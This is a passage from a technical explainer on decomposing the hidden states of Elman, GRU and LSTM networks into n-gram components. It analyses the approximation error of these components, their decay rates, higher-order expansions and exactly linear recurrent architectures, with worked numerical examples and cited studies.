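- $A(\text{good}) = 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 5 = -0.5$
- $A(\text{bad}) = 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 5 = 1.5$

The bigram component is −0.05 for "not good" and 0.15 for "not bad". In the full update, "not" changes the state by −0.036 before "good" and by 0.160 before "bad". "Not" therefore weakens both adjectives, which a single Elman unit cannot do. The small positive value that "not" leaves behind raises the update gate at the next token, so less of either adjective enters the state.

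The formula agrees with a published special case. *Preventing Gradient Explosions in Gated Recurrent Units* (Kanai, Fujiwara and Iwamura, 2017) linearises a GRU without biases around the zero state, with no input. Both gates are then ½ and the candidate is 0, so the token matrix is $\tfrac14 U_n + \tfrac12 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The paper proves that small states decay to zero if the largest singular value of $U_n$ (the most it can stretch any vector) is below 2. Kanai and colleagues then trained GRUs on the Penn Treebank under this constraint. Every run succeeded, and the best setting reached a test perplexity of 97.6, compared with 100.4 for the best setting of gradient clipping, the usual remedy for exploding gradients. The linearisation at zero was therefore useful for real networks, although the embeddings had been multiplied by 0.01 because the method assumes small inputs.

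The candidate term depends on where the reset gate is applied, which varies between versions of the GRU. In Sun and Lu's version, which PyTorch also uses, the gate scales the rows of $U_n$ and so controls what each unit receives. The original GRU applies the gate to the columns instead, which controls what each unit sends.

### LSTMs

The hidden state of an LSTM does not determine its memory cell, because $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$ and the output gate varies. An expansion in $h_{t-1}$ alone would miss the path along which an LSTM keeps information longest. Sun and Lu therefore put the cell on top of the hidden state in one vector of $2d$ entries:

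$$\begin{bmatrix} c_t \\ h_t \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} g_c(x_t) \\ g_h(x_t) \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} B & D \\ E & F \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} c_{t-1} \\ h_{t-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

With 300 units, the token matrix is 600 × 600 and has 360,000 entries, four times as many as for a GRU of the same size.

At the zero state, the gates are $i = \sigma(W_i x)$, $f = \sigma(W_f x)$ and $o = \sigma(W_o x)$, and the new content is $\tilde c = \tanh(W_c x)$. The token vector has two halves, $g_c = i \odot \tilde c$ and $g_h = o \odot \tanh(g_c)$. A change in the cell reaches the hidden state through the output gate and the slope of the outer tanh. Writing $m = o \odot (1 - \tanh^2(g_c))$ for that combined factor, the four blocks are:

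- **Old cell to new cell:** $B = \mathrm{diag}[f]$. The forget gate scales each entry of the cell, and the entries do not mix.
- **Old hidden state to new cell:** $D = \mathrm{diag}[i \odot (1-\tilde c^2)]\,U_c + \mathrm{diag}[\tilde c \odot i \odot (1-i)]\,U_i$. The hidden state changes both the new content and how much of it the input gate admits.
- **Old cell to new hidden state:** $E = \mathrm{diag}[m]\,B$. What remains of the old cell becomes visible through the output gate.
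- **Old hidden state to new hidden state:** $F = \mathrm{diag}[m]\,D + \mathrm{diag}[\tanh(g_c) \odot o \odot (1-o)]\,U_o$. The first part passes through the new cell. The second is there because the earlier hidden state also changes the output gate.

The second part of $D$ works like the update-gate term in a GRU. It changes sign with the new content $\tilde c$, so an earlier word that lowers the input gate can weaken both "good" and "bad".

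Each n-gram component now has a cell half and a hidden half, $v^c_{i:t}$ and $v^h_{i:t}$. Only the hidden half contributes to the prediction at position $t$, so Sun and Lu use it alone as the n-gram's representation. But the cell half is needed to compute later components. For any n-gram longer than one token, the blocks imply

$$v^h_{i:t} = m(x_t) \odot v^c_{i:t} + \mathrm{diag}[\tanh(g_c) \odot o \odot (1-o)]\,U_o\, v^h_{i:t-1},$$

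where the gates take their values for $x_t$. If $x_t$ closes the output gate in some unit, that unit's share of the component almost disappears from the prediction at $t$. It survives in the cell, and a later token can bring it back. Scores from the hidden half alone can therefore make an n-gram seem to lose its influence and then regain it.

### Interactions that vanish at the zero state

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, and Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive the Jacobians of both gated networks at an arbitrary state. Setting the previous state to zero in their formulas gives the matrices above, once one allows for their different conventions for the GRU's gates. Some terms drop out in the process because a factor in them is zero:

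| Network | What the earlier hidden state changes | Factor that multiplies the change | Present in $A(x)$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Candidate, directly | $1 - z_t$ | Yes |
| GRU | Update gate, acting on the candidate | $n_t$ | Yes |
| GRU | Update gate, acting on the copied state | $h_{t-1}$ | No |
| GRU | Reset gate | $U_n h_{t-1}$ | No |
| LSTM | New content | $i_t$ | Yes |
| LSTM | Input gate | $\tilde c_t$ | Yes |
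| LSTM | Output gate | $\tanh(c_t)$ | Yes |
| LSTM | Forget gate | $c_{t-1}$ | No |

In an LSTM, the earlier hidden state influences the forget gate through the matrix $U_f$. The forget gate multiplies the previous cell state, which the expansion sets to zero, so $U_f$ does not appear in $g(x)$ or $A(x)$. Since $U_f$ is one of the LSTM's four recurrent matrices, a quarter of the recurrent weights could be replaced with random numbers without changing any n-gram component. The same holds for $U_r$, one of the GRU's three recurrent matrices. These conclusions follow from the formulas alone and do not show how much a trained network relies on $U_f$ or $U_r$.

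The components keep the gates, but the forget gate now depends only on the current token, not on what came before. Suppose that a token on its own sets the forget gate of some unit to 0.5, while the earlier hidden state adds 2.1 inside the sigmoid. The running network then keeps 89% of that unit's cell, while the token matrix keeps 50%. An LSTM that had learned to keep a subject's number until the verb arrives, whatever words come between, might rely on the earlier hidden state to raise the forget gate in this way.

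The components omit the earlier state's influence on the gates, which can be large in random networks. Can and colleagues studied LSTMs with random weights and no input, so that only the earlier state could vary the gates. As they increased the size of the entries in $U_f$, more eigenvalues of the Jacobian gathered near 1. An eigenvalue near 1 corresponds to a pattern of activity that fades slowly, so the slow memory in these networks came from $U_f$, which the components omit. For GRUs, they found that gating has little effect at the zero state but shapes the eigenvalues much more once the network is active. A trained network that reads text can also open its forget gates through the current token, so it may depend less on $U_f$.

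The statement about $U_r$ has an exception. In PyTorch's GRU, which the forum thread *GRUcell is different in pytorch and tensorflow* writes out with its biases, one bias $b$ sits inside the bracket that the reset gate multiplies, as in $r_t \odot (U_n h_{t-1} + b)$. That bracket is not zero when the state is zero. The token matrix then gains the term

$$\mathrm{diag}\left[(1-z)\odot(1-n^2)\odot b \odot r \odot (1-r)\right]U_r,$$

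and the candidate at zero becomes $\tanh(W_n x + r \odot b)$, plus any bias outside the bracket. Anyone who extracts components from a PyTorch GRU with biases has to include both changes. In the TensorFlow version, the bias sits outside the product, and the influence of $U_r$ vanishes with or without it.

### What the gates add

Sun and Lu suggest that the gates make the n-gram components more expressive because the token matrices contain richer interactions. The formulas differ from the Elman network's in two separate ways.

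One is the diagonal path, $\mathrm{diag}[z]$ in the GRU and $\mathrm{diag}[f]$ in the LSTM's cell. Such a path does not require a gate. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyses the leaky integrator, which mixes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the new Elman state with a share $1-\alpha$ of the old state. Its token matrix is

$$A(x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{diag}\left[1 - \tanh^2(Wx)\right]U + (1-\alpha)I.$$

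Here every token preserves the same share of every unit's value. A gate lets this share vary by unit and token, so "the" can leave a unit unchanged while "but" clears it.

Token matrices also vary more from token to token in GRUs and LSTMs than in Elman networks. In an Elman network, $g(x)$ determines $A(x)$. In a GRU, the token matrix depends on three vectors of $d$ numbers, $r(x)$, $z(x)$ and $n(x)$, and in an LSTM it depends on four, so two tokens can have the same token vector but different effects on what came before. A word such as "not" can add little to the state while changing how the network treats the words around it.

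### How a component decays

Each new token's matrix multiplies every existing n-gram component, so a component persists over many tokens only if those matrices preserve it. In an Elman network, the row factors never exceed 1, so if the largest singular value of $U$ is below 1, every component shrinks at every step. If that value is above 1, components can grow or shrink. Similarly, Livi notes that the products of a running network's Jacobians shrink or grow exponentially with the number of steps.

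Invented numbers for one-unit networks show the size of the effect. In the Elman network, $U = 0.9$ and every later token has a token vector of 0.5, so the factor per token is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.675$. In the GRU, every later token has a candidate of 0.5 and a reset gate of 0.5, with $U_n = 0.9$ and $U_z = 1$. The last row covers only the path through the LSTM's cell, where the factor is the forget gate.

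| Network | Factor per token | Share left after ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 0.675 | 2.0% |
| GRU, update gate at 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.2% |
| GRU, update gate at 0.95 | 0.943 | 56% |
| GRU, update gate at 0.99 | 0.988 | 89% |
| LSTM cell, forget gate at 0.95 | 0.950 | 60% |

The GRU with a half-open gate loses the component faster than the Elman network does, so gates help only when they stay near 1.

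Raising $U$ to 4/3 would give the Elman network a factor of exactly 1 for these tokens. But ten tokens with a token vector of 0.8 would shrink the component to 0.06% of its size, and ten with a token vector of 0 would enlarge it almost eighteen times. The factor would stay at 1 only if every token vector had the same magnitude as these. In a gated network, by contrast, the factor barely depends on the candidate when the gate is near 1.

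In a GRU, the same gate controls copying and writing, so a unit that keeps most of its old state can add little to it. When the gate copies 0.95 of the old state, a candidate of 0.5 adds only 0.025. An LSTM has separate input and forget gates, so it can keep an old component and add a large new one to the same unit.

Gates in trained networks vary widely. For a unit whose forget gate is $f$, Mahto, Vo and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, define the forgetting time as $-1/\ln f$, the number of tokens over which the cell shrinks by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, ignoring any leakage through the hidden state. A gate of 0.5 gives 1.4 tokens and a gate of 0.95 gives 19.5. They estimated each unit's time from its average forget gate in an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, and found many short times with a long tail of slow units. They also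 trained the same network on artificial text generated from the treebank's bigram frequencies, where only the current word helps to predict the next one. There the times clustered around half a token, a forget gate of about 0.14, so the network had learned to discard its memory when longer n-grams were of no use.

Slow units help on real text. Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases to give the network a prescribed spread of forgetting times, with more slow units. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7, and predictions of rare words improved the most.

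Only a minority of LSTM units retain earlier context for long. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) gave a word-level LSTM different contexts followed by the same words, and measured how long its units continued to differ. About 70% of the 635 mapped units had a time scale under three words, although a few still differed after more than 20 tokens. Livi found a similar pattern in LSTMs on another task, where most units had time scales near two steps and a few were much slower. GRUs had a broad range of time scales.

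These measurements come from running networks, in which the earlier state also affects the gates, so the components themselves may decay at different rates. If the rates are similar, most entries of an n-gram component in an LSTM fall close to zero within a few tokens, and any influence a long n-gram still has on the prediction comes from a small number of units that decay slowly.

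## What the approximation leaves out

The context sum drops the remainder at every token. For trained networks, the resulting error is substantial and grows with the size of the recurrent weights.

### The error of a single step

Sun and Lu measured the remainder in trained sentiment classifiers on the SST-2 test set. At each position they took the true previous state, applied the first-order formula once, and compared the result with the true new state. The relative error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the true state:

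$$\frac{\lVert h_t - (g(x_t) + A(x_t)h_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}.$$

They trained each network with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training.

| Network | Weight decay 0.00001 | Weight decay 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| GRU | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| LSTM | 46.6% | 33.3% |

For scale, guessing an all-zero state every time would give an error of 100%. The stronger penalty removes about a third of the error in each network, but the LSTM remains the worst by a wide margin. One likely reason is that its memory cell can reach 3 or more by keeping most of its old value and adding a little at each token, whereas the entries of a hidden state stay between −1 and 1. The tanh on the output flattens such large values, but the linear formula doesn't. The approximation also drops the earlier state's influence on the LSTM's forget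 gate, because that influence vanishes at first order.

These averages measure the length of the error but not its direction. A large error may not change the prediction if it is orthogonal to the readout's weight vector, while a small error along that vector can reverse a close decision.

### How the errors accumulate

A one-step test starts from the true previous state, but the context sum never has access to that state. It builds each approximate state on the one before, with whatever error that one already contains. Write $\rho_t$ for the remainder at step $t$, evaluated at the true previous state, and $e_t = h_t - \hat h_t$ for the error of the context sum. Subtracting the simplified recurrence from the true one gives

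$$e_t = A(x_t)\,e_{t-1} + \rho_t, \qquad e_1 = 0.$$

The first token causes no error because the state before it is exactly zero. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$e_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} A(x_t)\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,\rho_i.$$

The total error has the same form as the context sum, with remainders in place of token vectors. Sun and Lu's percentages describe only the last term, $\rho_t$. The same matrices carry old components and old errors forward, so a network with a long memory also keeps its errors for a long time.

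Suppose no token matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor $k$, and no remainder is longer than $\rho$. The total error is then at most $\rho\,(1 + k + \cdots + k^{t-2})$. For $k = 0.9$, this bound never exceeds $10\rho$. For $k = 1$, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text, and for $k = 1.1$, it passes $1{,}000\rho$ by the fiftieth token. These are worst cases, since remainders in different directions partly cancel.

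In the one-unit network with $u = 0.8$, the full sum for "not good enough" is 0.664, which is 17% too high. Taking one linear step from the true state after "not good" gives 0.627, which is 10% too high.

Sun and Lu acknowledge that the errors accumulated over many steps can be large, particularly for the LSTM, and that the approximation "cannot fully replace standard RNNs". They give no figure for the accumulated error.

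Other ways of linearising recurrent networks have the same problem. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, expanded trained networks around their fixed points, the states that an update leaves unchanged. At each step they used the fixed point nearest to the current state, which should be a better expansion point than zero. The linearised network still diverged from the real one when run for many steps, so they had to compare one-step predictions instead. Their formula also linearises the effect of the input, which Sun and Lu's does not, so the size of the divergence does not carry over to Sun and Lu's formula.

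### Larger weights and the second-order term

In the one-unit network, the next term of the Taylor expansion is

$$-\tanh(a)\,(1 - \tanh^2(a))\,(u h)^2,$$

where $a$ is the input from the current token and $h$ is the previous state. It grows with the square of the recurrent weight, so a network with larger weights should have a much larger remainder. Raising $u$ from 0.8 to 2 and leaving everything else unchanged gives these values after "not good":

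| | $u = 0.8$ | $u = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.558 | 0.076 |
| First order (context sum) | 0.606 | 0.373 |
| With the second-order term | 0.563 | 0.100 |
| With the third-order term as well | 0.557 | 0.018 |

At $u = 2$ the context sum is almost five times the true state. Adding the second-order term removes about nine tenths of the error in both columns, reducing it from 0.048 to 0.004 for the smaller weight and from 0.298 to 0.025 for the larger. But 0.025 is still a third of the true state at $u = 2$, and the third-order term makes the estimate worse before later terms improve it.

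The series for tanh around $a$ converges only if $|uh|$ is below $\sqrt{a^2 + \pi^2/4}$, which is 1.86 for "good". With $u = 2$, an earlier state of $h = 0.95$ gives $|uh| = 1.9$, which is above that limit, so adding more terms would not recover the true value.

A one-step error can also be misleading with the larger weight, $u = 2$. After "not good enough", the true state is 0.337. One linear step from the true previous state gives 0.343, an error of under 2%, because that previous state happens to be close to zero. The full sum gives 0.915, an error of 171%. Almost all of this comes from the error at the previous step, which the matrix of "enough" nearly doubles.

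### Products of pairs of n-grams

If the second-order term repairs so much, it would be natural to add it to the n-gram components. The difficulty is that it contains the square of the previous state, and the previous state is itself a sum. For an Elman network the term is

$$-\,g(x_t)\odot\left(1 - g(x_t)^2\right)\odot (U h_{t-1})\odot(U h_{t-1}).$$

Replacing $h_{t-1}$ by its context sum turns the last two factors into

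$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} (U v_{i:t-1})\odot(U v_{j:t-1}).$$

Every pair of earlier n-grams now has its own term. At the end of a 54-token sentence, the longest in SST-2, there are 53 squares and 1,378 products of two different n-grams, compared with 54 first-order components.

Take "not good enough" again with $u = 0.8$. When the network reaches "enough", the context sum for the earlier words consists of 0.762 for "good" and −0.155 for "not good". The second-order term multiplies the square of their sum by −0.121, which gives −0.045 in all:

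- −0.070 from the square of the component for "good";
- −0.003 from the square of the component for "not good";
- +0.029 from twice the product of the two.

The last number exists only because both components are present, so neither alone accounts for it. Any rule for dividing it between them is a convention, and methods such as contextual decomposition use different ones.

When two n-grams end at the same token, the longer one contains the shorter, so their product depends only on the words of the longer one and can be assigned to it. If the series converges, applying this rule at every order gives exactly the differences $H(\text{not good enough}) - H(\text{good enough})$ and so on. The corrected components would therefore add up to the true state, but they would no longer have the simple form of a matrix product.

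Trained networks may make little use of products of this kind. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews changes its response to a word after a modifier such as "not" or "extremely". They measured the response by the Jacobian of the update with respect to the input, and modelled the change in this Jacobian as a sum of terms, each linear in the previous state. One term captured 83% of the variation across modifier words, two captured 96% and three 98%.

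Sun and Lu's expansion treats a term that multiplies the previous state by the current token as first order, because $A(x)h$ is linear in $h$ and can depend on $x$ in any way. Modelling the effect of "not" on the next word therefore seems to need few higher-order terms. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's percentages support a linear account of modifiers, but not necessarily the one built from $g$ and $A$. They measured the change from a point on the line of near-fixed points along which the network stores its running sentiment, and they fitted the coefficients to states the network visits. Such a fit can be accurate over a region where the tangent at zero is a poor approximation.

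### Expansions to higher orders

The Volterra series is a standard engineering tool for systems that respond nonlinearly to a sequence of inputs. *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* (2021) describes it as a power series in the past inputs. The first-order part is a weighted sum of those inputs, the second-order part is a weighted sum of products of two inputs from any two times, and so on. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (2020) proves that the expected output of a network with random noise has a Volterra series that converges when the inputs are small enough.

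The most developed result of this type comes from Fermanian, Marion and colleagues (2021), in *Framing RNN as a kernel method*. They study a residual network, in which each of the $T$ steps adds a small change to the old state:

$$h_{j+1} = h_j + \tfrac{1}{T} f(h_j, x_{j+1}).$$

As the steps become finer, the network approaches a differential equation and the input becomes a continuous path. Fermanian and colleagues expand the solution to any order $N$ and get an expression that is linear in the path's signature, which is the list of its iterated integrals. First-order entries add up the changes in the input, second-order entries add up products of an earlier change and a later one, and higher orders continue the pattern. The coefficients depend on the network's weights through repeated derivatives of the update at the initial state. If the activation function is the identity, they reduce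 to products of matrices applied to a vector, much like n-gram components.

The error bound for the expansion of order $N$ has the factor $d^{N+1}/(N+1)!$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input, multiplied by the size of the derivatives of order $N+1$. Whether the bound shrinks as $N$ grows depends on the weights. For a plain network with a smooth activation, the expansion provably converges if the overall norm of the weights is below $(1-L)/(8a^2d)$, where $L < 1$ bounds the length of the input path and $a$ is 4 for tanh. For 300-dimensional embeddings, this condition requires a norm below 0.00003.

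The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Fermanian and colleagues tested the expansion on a two-dimensional spiral, using networks with two hidden units and 1,000 random sets of weights. The error fell exponentially with $N$, even for weights well above the limit, though more slowly when the weights were larger. They did not test trained text models, and a long text does not fit their assumption of a short path. They left the convergence conditions for GRUs and LSTMs to future work.

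Higher-order expansions of recurrent networks exist, but their terms are not n-grams. A second-order signature entry adds up contributions from every ordered pair of positions in the text, adjacent or not. The number of terms also grows quickly. *KVNN* (2026) notes that a general Volterra term of order $r$ has on the order of $d^r$ coefficients for $d$ inputs. With 300 inputs, that is about 90,000 at second order and 27 million at third. Gaining accuracy from such an expansion therefore means losing most of the n-gram sum's readability.

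### A sum that a linear readout cannot separate

Even an accurate sum can be hard to read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30. The network reads the tokens, then a start signal, and has to output the same tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input. After a million training examples, networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated nearly all.

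Csordás and colleagues then asked how the state at the end of the input stores the tokens. They first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence, and counted the replacement as successful if the network then output the correspondingly mixed sequence. In a second version of the test, they looked for subspaces that store pairs of adjacent tokens.

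Both tests failed completely on the smallest networks. In those networks, the gate that admits new input closes gradually and in all units together as the sequence proceeds. This suggested a third hypothesis, that each token has the same direction wherever it occurs and a magnitude determined by its position. The researchers call this an onion representation. They tested it by learning one vector per token and one scale per position, then adding the scaled difference between a new token's vector and the old one's.

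| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion (one scale per position) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The entries are the shares of successful interventions. A control with the main scaling parameters fixed at 1 reached only 21%. The network reads an onion representation by outputting the token with the largest magnitude, taking it back as input, and removing it from the state, so that the next token has the largest magnitude. Probes that tried to decode the whole sequence at once, including a nonlinear one, failed on the 64-unit networks, while a probe that removed the tokens one by one got 98%.

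An onion representation saves space in a small hidden state. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions in a state with 64 dimensions, while the onion needs 30 directions and several scales. The onion intervention also works on the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success does not prove that a network relies on magnitudes alone. Csordás and colleagues say that an onion suits only tasks that require recalling items in a fixed order, and that they do not know whether it occurs in models trained on more realistic tasks.

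Later surveys have accepted the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists it among the counterexamples to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds only in some settings.

The finding is still consistent with additivity, because the onion state is approximately a weighted sum, with one scaled vector per token. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates two claims that people often merge: that a state represents its features linearly, and that a linear probe can recover them. Only the first is true of the onion state. Polarity scores are also linear readouts. This is harmless in a sentiment classifier, which reads the state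 only once, but in a network that generates text, a part of the state with almost no effect on the current output may determine a later one.

Sun and Lu's particular sum would probably also misdescribe these GRUs. The gate is open for a token at the start of a sequence and nearly closed for the same token at the end, so it must depend on the earlier state. The expansion evaluates every token's gate at the zero state, as if each token came first. Its components would therefore tend to write every new token at full strength over the old ones, while the trained network keeps the first token strongest. Csordás and colleagues did not compute these components, so this is a prediction from the formulas.

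### The cost of making networks more linear

Sun and Lu suggest weight decay and spectral normalisation to stop the gap from growing without limit. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, so that it cannot lengthen any vector. In an Elman network, this prevents every token matrix from enlarging earlier errors, so the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens. In gated networks, the token matrix has other terms, so this guarantee does not follow. Sun and Lu applied spectral normalisation to the recurrent matrices of the standard networks in their sentiment experiments, so their one-step errors probably come from networks that were easier to approximate than usual.

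Both remedies change the network rather than the explanation. In the one-unit example, lowering $u$ from 2 to 0.8 cuts the error after "not good" from 0.298 to 0.048, partly because the context now has less effect. This also weakens negation. "Not" lowers the state for "good" from 0.762 to 0.076 when $u$ is 2, but only to 0.558 when $u$ is 0.8.

The loss in performance depends on the type of network. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) compares ordinary networks with versions whose training keeps the recurrent weights within a stable range. For plain recurrent networks, the two versions performed about equally on every task. For LSTMs, the stable version did worse at language modelling, and the paper raises the possibility that some tasks need the capacity that stability removes.

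Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so equal performance would not show that they work alike. Smith and colleagues trained a network jointly with its own linearised version and penalised any difference between their states. The linear version could then run through whole sequences without diverging. But on a task that required a GRU to remember three binary values, joint training produced a different arrangement of fixed points from ordinary training, even when it started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. On two other tasks, joint training made no dramatic difference to the fixed points. Fermanian and colleagues similarly found that a network trained with a penalty based on their expansion learned different weights, although the overall size of the weights was about the same.

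Somebody who plans to use the regularised network can reasonably explain that one. For a network that already exists, retraining it to suit the explanation changes the subject. Moving the expansion point would leave the network alone. Expanding around any fixed state $h^*$ gives

$$h_t \approx h^* + \sum_{i=1}^{t} J(x_t)\cdots J(x_{i+1})\left[f(x_i,h^*) - h^*\right] - J(x_t)\cdots J(x_1)\,h^*,$$

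where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the update at $h^*$. The parts are still context-independent, and they may be more accurate if $h^*$ lies closer to the states that the network usually visits. In exchange, the sum gains a constant and a term for the starting state, and the first token is no longer exact. The scores of the n-grams also change with the choice of $h^*$, although the network is the same. Choosing a new expansion point at every step, as Smith and colleagues do, can reduce the error further, but then each matrix depends on the earlier words and the parts stop being context-independent.

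## Networks whose hidden state is exactly such a sum

The context sum has a remainder because the updates of Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs are nonlinear in the previous state. If a network's update has the form $h_t = A(x_t)h_{t-1} + g(x_t)$, the first-order expansion is exact, so there is no remainder. Some researchers built networks of this form so they could interpret them, and others adopted it because it makes training fast. The memory cell of an ordinary LSTM is also an exact sum, but its terms depend on the earlier text.

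### Input switched affine networks

The input switched affine network of Foerster and colleagues learns a separate matrix $W_x$ and vector $b_x$ for every token $x$:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Here $W_x$ is the token matrix and $b_x$ is the token vector. The hidden state is exactly the sum of the n-gram components, and each component depends only on the tokens of its own n-gram. The learned initial state $h_0$ adds one more term, which is $h_0$ transformed by every token so far.

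Because the sum is exact and its terms do not depend on context, subtracting every term that starts before position $i$ leaves the state the network would reach by reading the text from position $i$ onwards, starting from a zero state. Subtracting these terms therefore gives the same prediction as deleting the text before position $i$.

Foerster and colleagues give an example from a network trained on Text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. After "annual reve", the next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The components that start at the space before "reve" or later favour "r". Adding those that start in "annual" changes the prediction to "n".

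The average size of a character's contribution decays exponentially, at a fast rate over the first ten characters or so and a slow rate after that. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the fast rate reflects decay within a word and the slow one decay across words. When they kept only the components for the most recent characters, predictions improved quickly up to ten characters of history and then levelled off.

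This network has 216 hidden units and 27 logits, so the readout depends on only 27 directions of the state. The length of $b_x$ correlates strongly with the log-frequency of the character $x$, but almost all of that correlation comes from directions that don't affect the logits.

The affine network's readout bias alone gives roughly the frequencies of single characters, and adding the component for the current character gives roughly the bigram frequencies in the training text. Foerster and colleagues report a match with counts only for these two cases. Longer n-grams add corrections that shrink towards zero with distance. A back-off n-gram model also combines n-grams of several lengths, but it estimates the next character's probability by adding smoothed count ratios, with lower weights for the shorter n-grams. The affine network adds logits instead, which multiplies probabilities.

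How much this design hurts performance depends on the task. The usual score for character models is bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$ for the correct next character, where lower is better.

| Task | Affine network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Text8, 80,000 parameters | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Text8, 1.28 million parameters | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 1.40 (18 million), 1.36 (41 million) | 1.1 (44 million) |

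Switching between matrices is essential. A linear network with one matrix for all characters scored 3.1 on Text8, barely better than a naive Bayes model's 3.3.

The number of parameters grows with the vocabulary because each token has its own matrix. In the larger Text8 network, the 27 matrices already contain 99% of the parameters. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as tokens, a vocabulary of 729, the LSTM did better at equal size, with 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, matrices of the same size would contain 467 million parameters. The near-tie on Text8 is therefore weak evidence about how word-level models would compare.

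Networks of this form can also hold information over long distances. Foerster and colleagues trained one with 35 units to report, one step late, how deeply two kinds of brackets are nested, from 0 to 5 each. Because no tanh acts on individual units, they could rewrite the state in a more convenient basis. In that basis four entries are active, two marking the current depths and two marking the depths to be output. The matrix for "[" moves the mark for square brackets up one place, to a maximum of 5, and leaves the mark for round brackets unchanged. The matrices move the marks without shrinking them, so a count need not fade however many characters separate the brackets.

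The n-gram sum is exact for such a counter, but the matrices themselves explain the counter better. In an idealised version, the initial state marks a depth of 0, the matrices move that mark, and every $b_x$ is zero. The only non-zero term is then the one that starts from the initial state, which multiplies together the matrices for the whole text.

### The memory cell of an LSTM

An ordinary LSTM contains an exact sum as well. Unrolling its cell update, $c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, in the same way as the context sum gives

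$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \odot \tilde c_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t.$$

The cell state is a weighted sum with one term per token. Each term's weight is the input gate at that token's step multiplied by every later forget gate, so it can only shrink over time.

These parts depend on context. The new content $\tilde c_j$ and the input gate $i_j$ both depend on $h_{j-1}$, and therefore on every token before position $j$. The later forget gates depend on earlier hidden states in the same way. Suppose that in a single unit, the token "good" gives $\tilde c = \tanh(1 + h)$ and $i = \sigma(2h)$, where $h$ is the previous hidden state. The amount added to the cell is then 0.66 if the earlier text has left $h = 0.5$, but 0.12 if it has left $h = -0.5$. The sum is exact in both cases, but the contribution of "good" changes with the text before it.

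The sum also describes only the LSTM's cell state $c_t$. The prediction uses the hidden state $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, and the tanh of a sum is not generally the sum of the tanhs. Methods that extract phrases from an LSTM through its cell state therefore need a rule for dividing $\tanh(c_t)$ among the terms of the sum. Foerster and colleagues describe one such decomposition as exact but not unique.

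Levy and colleagues tested how much an LSTM's performance depends on the past entering through $\tilde c_j$ and the gates. They removed these connections in stages and retrained the network each time. They used settings that other researchers had tuned for the full LSTM, so the comparison favours it. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank for two model sizes. It also gives BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better), for English–German translation.

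| Network | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, large | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.19 |
| New content from the current token only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 |
| The same, without an output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 38.36 |
| New content and gates from the current token only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 |

Removing the inner recurrent layer, which lets the past influence the new content, improved perplexity and reduced translation quality only slightly. Removing the gates and the cell severely hurt performance. Levy and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's performance comes mostly from the weighted sum.

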